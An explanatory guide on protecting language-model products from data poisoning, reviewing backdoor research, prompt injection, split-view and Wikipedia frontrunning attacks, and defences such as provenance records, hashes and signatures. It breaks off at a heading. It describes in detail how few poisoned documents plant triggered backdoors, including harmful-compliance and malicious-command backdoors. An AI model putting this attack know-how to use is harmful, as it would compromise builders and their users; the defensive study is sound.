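# Securing large language model products: protecting training data from poisoning and monitoring models after release

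## How a language-model product is trained, deployed and changed after release

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and it learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Companies build these models into products such as customer-support assistants, coding tools and search engines. Few of those companies wrote the text their model learned from, and many have never seen it. Attackers can change what a model does by getting material into that text, a practice known as data poisoning. The product also keeps changing after release, sometimes because of its maker and sometimes because of someone else, so a test it passed in March is weak evidence about how it behaves in September. Protecting the training data and monitoring the released product both depend on knowing where the product can change and who can change it. Below,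 "builder" means any organisation that makes a product from a language model, whether it trains the model, adapts someone else's or only connects to one.

### From raw text to a support assistant

Take a retailer of household appliances that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders, refunds and repairs.

Training begins with pretraining, which uses by far the most data. A developer collects a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Formally, the goal is to minimize the sum of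 −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 1/100 adds 4.6. After enough training, the model can continue a recipe, a contract or a returns policy. Every document in the corpus affects the weights, and nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true or who put it there.

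The retailer skips this stage because of the cost and starts from a base model, one that someone else has already trained. Its engineers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a much smaller, chosen dataset, such as 5,000 past support conversations. Afterwards, the assistant asks for the order number first and writes in the shop's tone.

Preference tuning usually follows. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The retailer's raters might favour answers that admit when a delivery date is uncertain. In one common version, engineers train a separate model to predict the ratings, then tune the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Other methods train the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. If a builder accepts ratings from the public,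 attackers can submit ratings too and so influence the model.

After training, the retailer has a file of weights, which needs other software around it to become a product. For each request, that software assembles one long text containing the builder's standing instructions (answer only questions about our goods, never promise a refund), the conversation so far and the customer's new message. The text also includes passages from a retrieval store, a collection of documents, such as manuals and the returns policy, that the product searches before it answers. It may include notes from memory too, such as that this customer owns a certain dishwasher and prefers email. The model replies to the whole text, and filters check the customer's message on its way in and the reply on its way out. When a customer asks how long she has to return a toaster, the "30 days" in the answer probably comes from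 a document in the store, so retraining the model would be the wrong way to correct it.

### What stays fixed and what moves

In most products, an assistant does not learn from each conversation as it happens. Using a model leaves its weights unchanged; they change only when someone runs training again and deploys the result. The assistant seems to learn within a conversation because the software sends the earlier messages along with each new one. Two different answers to the same question do not prove that anything has changed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that such systems typically give varying outputs under identical conditions.

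The product around the weights is much less stable, and the weights themselves change if the builder retrains the model. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the model each quarter on recent conversations and customers' ratings. Any customer can then influence the model, including one who has opened fifty accounts. That influence takes effect only after the next training run, weeks or months later, but it then reaches every user at once. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, classes both corrupted training data and corrupted user feedback as data poisoning. The corresponding rule in *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, is to retest the model each time new data or user feedback enters it.

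Memory works faster, since a note can take effect in the customer's next session. The customer can influence the notes, and so can anyone who writes an email or web page that the assistant takes notes from. A bad note normally harms only one account, unless the builder lets a team or company share a memory.

An edit to the retrieval store can reach customers within minutes, once the software has indexed the new text, and it affects everyone whose question retrieves that document. At the retailer, the staff who maintain the returns policy can change the product's answers this way. If the retrieval store also includes product reviews or manufacturers' leaflets, the people who write those can do the same, even if nobody intended to let them.

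The supplier can also replace the model overnight if the retailer reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which the retailer's software sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers. Every answer may then change even though the retailer's staff have changed nothing, and instructions that worked on the old version may fail on the new one. NCSC asks suppliers to treat major updates like new versions, to offer previews and to let customers choose a version by name. Choosing a named version delays the change but doesn't prevent it, because suppliers retire old models. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. The retailer can also cause a sudden change itself, because an engineer who rewrites the assistant's standing instructions changes its behaviour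 the same day.

Finally, people start using the product differently. Customers who began by asking where their parcel was find the assistant helpful and start asking whether a gas hob that smells odd is safe to light. No component has changed since release, so the model's version number doesn't show that the product now does a riskier job than the one the retailer tested. This change usually takes weeks or months, though a product recall could cause it in a day. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how to document "interpretive drift", meaning how using a system changes people's behaviour.

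### Poisoning, backdoors and drift

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might slip a few hundred invented conversations into the retailer's fine-tuning set in which the assistant recommends a blue kettle, whatever the customer asked. The tuned model may then recommend blue kettles to everyone, and a tester would notice this within the hour.

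A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. In a subtler version of the kettle prank, the assistant recommends the blue kettle only to customers who mention marmalade, so "marmalade" is the trigger. A tester who never types the word sees only normal behaviour, and average quality scores don't change. Planting a backdoor can require little poisoned data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple one with about 250 documents.

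Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how it behaves, whatever the cause. If the retailer opens a shop in Lyon and a fifth of the messages start arriving in French, the assistant's inputs have drifted without any attack. NSA uses the word more narrowly, for changes in the statistical properties of the input data. Its example is an upstream source that switches from miles to kilometres.

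According to the same guidance, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be poisoning. This is a reasonable first guess for a system with a single accuracy figure that can be tracked weekly, but it works poorly for a language-model product. A supplier's new version can change behaviour overnight with no attacker involved, an attacker can submit false ratings a few at a time, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone supplies the trigger.

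Prompt injection is a different attack from poisoning, and the NCSC names it separately. The attacker puts instructions into the text that the model receives with a request, and the model follows them as though the builder had written them. For example, a customer might paste in a product review containing a line that tells the assistant to answer in rhyme. The assistant would rhyme for that customer but not for the next one, because the line doesn't change the model's weights. Deleting the line ends the effect, whereas a poisoned model keeps its planted behaviour until someone retrains or replaces it.

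The two attacks can overlap. If the rhyming review is in the retrieval store, the model receives the instruction every time the software fetches that review, so the effect persists even though the weights haven't changed. If the retailer later fine-tunes the model on conversation logs that include the rhymes, the injected text becomes training data.

### Security by design

Security by design means choosing a product's protections before building it and giving each protection a named owner. The idea is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was economy of mechanism, which *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains by noting that a simpler design is easier to test. Another was fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless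 someone has granted it. Both apply almost directly to the retailer's assistant. If the assistant doesn't need a memory, leaving it out is the easiest way to prevent memory tampering.

The modern phrase "secure by design" owes much to *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, guidance for all software makers that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with nine other agencies in April 2023. The agencies objected that manufacturers shipped flawed products and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. Makers of secure-by-design products treat customers' security as a business goal before development starts, and CISA warns that security "cannot be 'bolted on' later". The agencies concede that this approach may raise development costs and that the resulting products will still have vulnerabilities.

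They also suggest appointing a software security leader or team. For a language-model product, it makes sense to also give each protection its own owner, because the parts that can change belong to different departments. At the retailer, the head of customer service might own the policy documents in the store, and an engineer might own the choice of model version. Someone must also own the decision about whether customers' conversations may ever become training data, because otherwise whoever next needs a dataset tends to make it.

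In a June 2023 speech, Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, warned against retrofitting security into AI systems years later. International guidelines backed by agencies from 18 countries followed in November. They cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. At the design stage, the NCSC and its partners advise builders to decide first whether AI is the right way to do the task, and then to consider security as well as price when choosing between training a model, adapting an existing one and calling one over an API. Builders that import someone else's weights should treat them as untrusted code, since loading the file can run a hostile program.

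In May 2025 the joint guidance on AI data security narrowed the subject from the whole system to its data. NSA and its partners take six lifecycle stages from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the retailer's project passes through them like this:

1. Plan and design: the retailer decides what data it will use and models the threats to it.
2. Collect and process data: staff gather old conversations, strip out personal details and limit who can alter the files.
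3. Build and use the model: engineers fine-tune on machines that they have secured against tampering.
4. Verify and validate: testers examine the result, with hostile inputs among the tests.
5. Deploy and use: the assistant goes live, with strict limits on access and a watch for odd behaviour.
6. Operate and monitor: the retailer keeps reassessing the risks, audits its security and has a plan for incidents.

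The agencies list the data supply chain as a risk in all six stages, malicious modification in every stage after the first, and drift in the last two. A builder must test again after new data or feedback, so it returns to the fourth stage for as long as it retrains the model. Because the guidance covers machine learning in general, its standard remedy for drift is to update the model regularly with current data, which does not help a company that cannot train the model it uses. A later European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), groups 13 principles into five stages, including a separate one for the end of a system's life.

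### Who controls what

NCSC observes that it is becoming uncommon for responsibility to be divided simply between a provider who makes the system and a user who uses it. The retailer, for example, is a provider to its customers and a user to the company that supplies its model. Under the guidelines, suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for security further down the chain, because buyers can seldom see enough to judge the risk. A small retailer can do little to enforce this beyond its contract and any legal duties the supplier has. NSA advises builders to obtain assurances that a base model's training data contained no known compromised material. Such an assurance is useful, but the word "known" limits it considerably, because a supplier can honestly give it about data it has hardly examined.

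A builder that downloads a base model and fine-tunes it can keep running the tuned copy for as long as it likes. But if the builder fine-tunes through a supplier's service, the supplier holds the weights, and the builder may lose the tuned model when the supplier retires the base model.

| | Builder that trains its own model | Builder that fine-tunes a base model | Builder that only calls a model over an interface |
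|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Chooses and screens it | Inherits it; can ask for assurances | Inherits it; can ask for assurances |
| Fine-tuning data and ratings | Controls them | Controls its own; inherits those of earlier rounds | Inherits them; the contract settles whether its users' conversations join them |
| Weights and timing of new versions | Controls both | Controls both if it holds a copy; otherwise shares control with the supplier | Supplier decides; builder can name a version where the supplier allows it |
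| Instructions and filters | Controls them | Controls them, though a hosted service may add filters | Controls its own; supplier may add or change others |
| Retrieval store and memory | Controls them | Controls them, unless a supplier hosts them | Controls them, unless a supplier hosts them |
| What it can test | Data, weights and behaviour | Its own data, behaviour, and the weights if it holds a copy | Behaviour, and its own documents and notes |
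| What it can roll back | Everything it has kept | Everything it has kept; a hosted model only while the supplier offers it | Instructions, store and memory; the model only while the supplier offers the old version |

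## How many poisoned documents it takes to change a model

Researchers used to describe data poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. In pretraining experiments from 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the text. If attackers need a fixed share, large models are fairly safe, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights gets 260 billion tokens. To reach 0.1%, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

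Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for several simple backdoors, an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the paper, announced the result under the same title and suggested that attackers "may just need a small, fixed amount" of poisoned data.

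### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on the usual 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount in separate runs. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The researchers ran every combination three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, to check that the results weren't luck.

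The researchers tried to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers chose this crude behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions or refuse requests.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. For a text of T tokens it is exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)), the exponential of the average penalty per token in the pretraining formula above. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than fluent prose. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations.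 An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The researchers didn't test any number in between, so the threshold for this backdoor is somewhere in that range.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The shares are tiny, and they shrink as the models grow:

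| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Poisoning with 100 documents failed even in the smallest training set (6 billion tokens), where they made up about 0.0028% of the text. That is about 17 times the share that worked on the largest model.

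Nobody has fully explained this. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so it probably gives the model little evidence against the planted association. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a toy classifier mathematically. If the classifier can't form new features during training, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 must make the trigger 10 times stronger to compensate. If it can, the trigger need only be about 3 times stronger. This helps to explain why small poisoned shares are more effective than older theory suggested. It doesn't predict a constant count, though, because a smaller share always requires a stronger trigger in their model.

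### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also planted a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy its developers had published from halfway through training, and varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

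The number of poisoned samples needed was quite different from 250, however. In one test, the researchers took copies of the model from early, midway and late in pretraining and trained each on a few batches containing only poisoned samples. A batch is the group of samples used for a single adjustment of the weights. Four batches of 1,024 samples, about 4,100 in total, produced a strong backdoor in every copy. Poison seems to be less effective per sample when it is packed densely into batches, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments. The number needed stays nearly constant as clean data grows, but it varies a great deal between attacks.

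Most builders are more exposed at the fine-tuning stage, where datasets are smaller and the builder chooses them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The one model they examined closely, which had 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it.

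That poisoned model also scored 75% on an easy science quiz, against 50% for a model fine-tuned without poison, so a builder who compared only the quiz scores would have released the poisoned one. Both scored below the original model's 95%, partly because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions.

The team repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. Making GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it had with Llama. The researchers couldn't say why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

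The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" rather than constant because it rises slightly as the dataset grows. In the curves that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. On the Llama curve, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises that number by three or four. The researchers warn that slightly different data could produce a different equation, so the curve is more useful for describing their results than for forecasting.

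The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends heavily on the builder's training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the model's weights. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold on GPT-3.5-turbo cut the number needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20.

Later work has found that a similarly small number of poisoned samples can plant a backdoor with a less obvious trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the length of the input, so it needs no special word. Fewer than 100 poisoned samples were enough to plant it.

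### What further clean training does

A backdoor can fade if training continues on clean data. After the language-switching attack reached nearly 100% success on Pythia, Souly and colleagues trained the model for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They declined to draw a rule from only three cases. In another run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of clean training lowered the success rate by about the same amount, and the decline kept slowing.

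The backdoor also became more precise during that run. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training mostly stopped this but left much of the backdoor in place, so a tester was less likely to find it by accident.

When the researchers put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with clean examples, the attack's success rate on Llama fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. The attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the data, as it is when a builder shuffles its dataset. A builder might therefore benefit from training on its most trusted data last, although the experiments did not test this as a defence.

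### Whether the result carries over to commercial models

The number of poisoned documents needed stayed flat across a more than twentyfold range of model sizes, but the largest model in the experiment had only 13 billion weights. Leading commercial models are far larger, and nobody has published a comparable test well above 13 billion. The available evidence gives no reason to think that size protects a model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. Their most successful attack had a success rate of 13.1% on the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% on the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% on the one with 4 billion.

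That study also tested a far more damaging behaviour than gibberish. The models were agents that could run commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor made them download and run an attacker's program. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through the usual later stages on clean data: instruction fine-tuning, preference tuning, and practice on command-line tasks that a program could mark. The backdoor survived all three stages, and the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

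Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each request and counted a success if any try contained the command, so an agent could score 92.7% while producing the command in only about 8% of single tries. The trigger also favoured the attacker, because it was a type of file path that users of a particular company's machines would type anyway. With a rare string that someone must slip into the agent's input, the figure was 10.5%.

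Both figures came from poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of triggered requests and never on the same tasks without the trigger. The backdoor was therefore real but very weak, even with ten times as many poisoned documents as in the gibberish experiment. The result also came from a single training run. A builder shouldn't assume that 250 documents are enough to plant any behaviour an attacker might want.

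Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later safety training. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether their pretraining backdoors would survive a realistic version of that training, although Hu and colleagues cite them as having shown that the backdoors do. In a small simulation, Souly's team removed most of the language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning poisoned models to answer German questions in English. However, the team knew which behaviour to train against, and a builder usually doesn't know this.

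Later training may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker who wants to shift opinions. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. They measured how often each model found the favourable sentence more probable than the same sentence with the names swapped. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, that share rose by 19 percentage points in a model with 1.3 billion weights, but 2.6 points of the increase remained after clean instruction fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point increase.

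Larger models kept less of the bias, whereas in Hu's experiment they showed more of the backdoor. The difference may come from the trigger, because ordinary instruction data trains a model's general way of answering, including how it compares products, but rarely contains a backdoor's trigger. This is only a plausible explanation, since the two teams also used different models and training data.

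The attacker must also get the documents into the corpus, and most attempts fail. Graf and colleagues simulated one route, posting comments on public web pages, and estimated that 0.13% of attempts would survive collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Software can post comments at that scale, so the low success rate makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The estimate is based on one openly documented filtering process, and a commercial developer's may be stricter or looser.

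For a company like the appliance retailer, its own fine-tuning set is a more immediate danger than the pretraining data it inherits. In a set of 5,000 conversations, 50 to 90 poisoned ones make up 1% to 1.8%, and a few customers with spare accounts could supply that many in an afternoon.

### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

In its guidance on AI data security, NSA recommends adding more training data to protect against deliberately inaccurate information. The added data is meant to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. One suggested method is data augmentation, or making slightly altered copies of existing samples. The advice applies only when the poisoned examples are "small in number".

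Adding clean data fails as a defense against backdoors, even when there is far more of it than poisoned data. In the 13-billion-weight model, clean tokens outnumbered poisoned ones by about 620,000 to 1, and the model still learned the backdoor. Suppose the retailer has 80 poisoned conversations among its 5,000 and collects another 5,000 clean ones. The poisoned share halves, from 1.6% to 0.8%, but the 80 poisoned conversations remain. That is within the range that was enough to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo with both 1,000 and 100,000 training examples. Finding and deleting 60 of the poisoned conversations would help far more than adding the clean ones.

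The advice is partly right if "small in number" means fewer documents than the attack needs. The model is then likely to ignore the poison, as it did with 100 documents of gibberish. But 100 documents failed in the smallest training set as well as the largest, so the extra clean text wasn't what protected the model. The builder is safe when few enough poisoned documents got in, and it can't tell that from the size of its dataset.

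Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the German instruction, for prompts that didn't mention Michael. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

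Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Every one combines a number task with the name Michael, so training can tie the hidden German habit to the task, and the habit then stays out of ordinary conversation. The clean examples show number tasks without the habit, which leaves the name as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

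L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c stand for the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

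The experiments broadly agree with the formula. When general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. The effect was smaller in a similar test with a harmful trait, where the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under a special instruction. Matched clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, and general instruction data still raised it to 9.7%.

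This is a problem for the official advice, because a builder that wants more data will naturally collect more of the same kind. But it doesn't justify avoiding clean data. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and a light form of fine-tuning, and they did not test pretraining. The German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples even with plenty of clean ones, and it weakened again when the average batch held less than one poisoned example. Clarke and colleagues also cite studies in which clean data helped. In one, by Rando and Tramèr, a general-purpose backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

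Outnumbering poisoned documents with clean ones makes more sense when the attacker only wants to make the model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text by a relative amount that roughly followed C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Under this relationship, diluting the poison reduces the damage. Dilution should also reduce the harm from scattered errors, such as a few support conversations that quote the wrong delivery charge, as long as most others quote the right one.

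Another problem with augmentation is that it multiplies poisoned conversations if the builder hasn't screened the data first. A program that makes three altered copies of every conversation turns 20 poisoned conversations into 80, even though their share of the data stays the same.

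## Choosing data sources and proving the data has not been altered

Because a few dozen poisoned conversations can be enough to backdoor a fine-tuned model, a builder has to control who can put text into its training data, and it has to notice if anyone changes that text after approval. The work goes in this order:

1. List every source of training text, including text that contractors or other models write.
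2. Rank the sources by who can write to them.
3. Record the provenance of each file, meaning where it came from and who has changed it.
4. Hash and sign each file on arrival.
5. Restrict who can change the files, and log every change.
6. Check the hashes and signatures again before each training run.
7. If any check fails, stop the run and audit the whole dataset.

Most of these steps follow the joint guidance from NSA and its partners, which also recommends that builders use authoritative sources where possible. Ranking sources by write access is a practical way to decide which ones count as authoritative.

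### Who can write to each source

For the appliance retailer, the ranking might look like this, with the safest source first:

| Source | Who can write to it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy and manuals | A few named employees | Personal accounts and a log of edits |
| Repair conversations from a contractor | The contractor's staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems | Batches that the contractor signs |
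| Past customer conversations | Any customer | Screening of the content |
| A public dataset of web links | Whoever owns each site on the day of the download | A hash of each item from the day of collection |
| A snapshot of Wikipedia | Anyone whose edit survives until the snapshot | A delay that gives editors time to undo bad edits |
| A raw web crawl | Anyone with a web page or access to a comment box | Agreement among many sites, or leaving it out |

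A source with a good reputation can still supply bad training data. Wikipedia is fairly reliable for its readers because editors remove bad text quickly, but a training set contains a single snapshot of each page, which may include bad text that editors later removed.

The provenance record should give each file's source, collection date, collector and every later change. When a builder adds altered copies of a data record, NSA advises storing each copy as a new entry that documents the alteration. If another model wrote the text, the provenance record should also give that model's name, version and instructions, since such text can carry a habit that no reader would spot, as the number lists of Clarke and colleagues did.

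### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and even the smallest edit gives a completely different one. For example, the code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. Two different files could in principle share a code, but nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256.

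A hash stored in the same folder as the data can reveal accidental damage, such as an incomplete download. It doesn't reveal tampering by an attacker who can edit the folder, because the attacker can replace the hash too.

A digital signature deals with this problem. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, explains that signing software hashes the file and then signs the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that hash. An attacker who changes the file can't produce a new valid signature without stealing the private key. NSA recommends that builders sign the original data, that each person who revises it sign the revision, and that they use signature methods a future quantum computer could not break.

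Sigstore, a free signing system, spares signers from having to keep private keys safe for years. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and a public log then records the signature. The person who checks the signature must state whose it should be, because an attacker can make a valid signature under their own name. The example command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes the expected identity for this reason.

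An append-only log is a record that people can add to but can't quietly rewrite. A common design chains the entries together with hashes:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ eₖ)

Here eₖ is the new entry, hₖ₋₁ is the code stored with the previous one, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 12, its code changes, and so does every code after it. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute the chain, so the builder should regularly copy the latest code to a place that the log's administrators can't reach.

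The NSA concedes that builders sometimes need to delete old data, which they can't do if the data is in a log that nobody may edit. If the retailer stores only hashes in the log and keeps the conversations elsewhere, it can delete a customer's conversation without breaking the chain of hashes.

### Expired domains

Many large public datasets are lists of web addresses. Publishing the content itself would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems, so each user downloads it from the original sites, sometimes years after the curator saw it.

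By then, some of the sites' owners have stopped paying for their domains, and anyone can buy them. The new owner controls what later users of the dataset download from that domain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content at the same address. They calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images. NSA cites the same research in estimating that effective poisoning costs roughly $60 to $1,000.

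Most of the datasets in the study pair images with captions, and the attacker could change only the images. Altering 1,000 images still made a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. Language-model datasets that consist of links to text have the same weakness.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned error messages instead. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none. In the worst case they found, a domain speculator had replaced the images with advertisements.

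Curators can guard against altered data by publishing a hash of every item, so that the user's software can discard anything that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators, six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them.

The curator has to compute each item's hash when collecting it, because the content may change before the dataset is published. Collecting the COYO-700M image dataset took nearly a year, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. If an attacker had replaced those images before the release, hashes computed that day would have matched the replacements.

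Strict checking also throws away a lot of harmless data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded most of the others. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft an image to fool them. A builder avoids this trade-off if it can get the dataset as files from a trusted curator.

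### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its content twice a month, and model developers train on those snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But if an attacker changes a page shortly before the snapshot program copies it, the bad text stays in that snapshot even after an editor repairs the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

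They estimated how much of English Wikipedia an attacker could poison without editing anything themselves. From past snapshots they worked out how accurately someone could predict when the program would reach each page, and from 18 months of edits they measured how quickly editors undo changes. The share of malicious edits that reach the snapshot is

A(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ)(1 − lᵢ)

where N is the number of pages and a is how far the attacker shifts each edit from the predicted copying time. For page i, rᵢ is the probability that an editor undoes the change before the program copies the page, and lᵢ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. Editing earlier lowers the risk of missing the snapshot but gives editors more time. The best compromise gave A = 0.065, the source of the 6.5% in NSA's guidance.

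The NSA presents the 6.5% figure with fewer reservations than the researchers did. They assumed that Wikipedia would not block or slow down an account making huge numbers of edits, and they thought poisoning on that scale was unlikely ever to happen. But an attacker doesn't need 6.5%, because the simplest pretraining backdoor took 250 documents, and an attacker could choose pages that few editors watch. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets, and the estimates for 35 other languages ran as high as 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

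The defence is to require bad edits to survive longer before they can reach the training data. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order over 24 hours, which the researchers estimate would protect about 90% of pages from an attacker who gives up after one attempt. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and then apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting five minutes catches about half of the edits that English Wikipedia's editors eventually undo, while waiting a full day catches 90%.

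Both changes are up to Wikipedia. The NSA tells users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, without naming one. A builder could get part of the benefit on its own by comparing its snapshot with the next one and dropping any passage that editors removed in between. This won't catch subtle changes that look correct to human editors.

### Why raw web crawls are harder to protect

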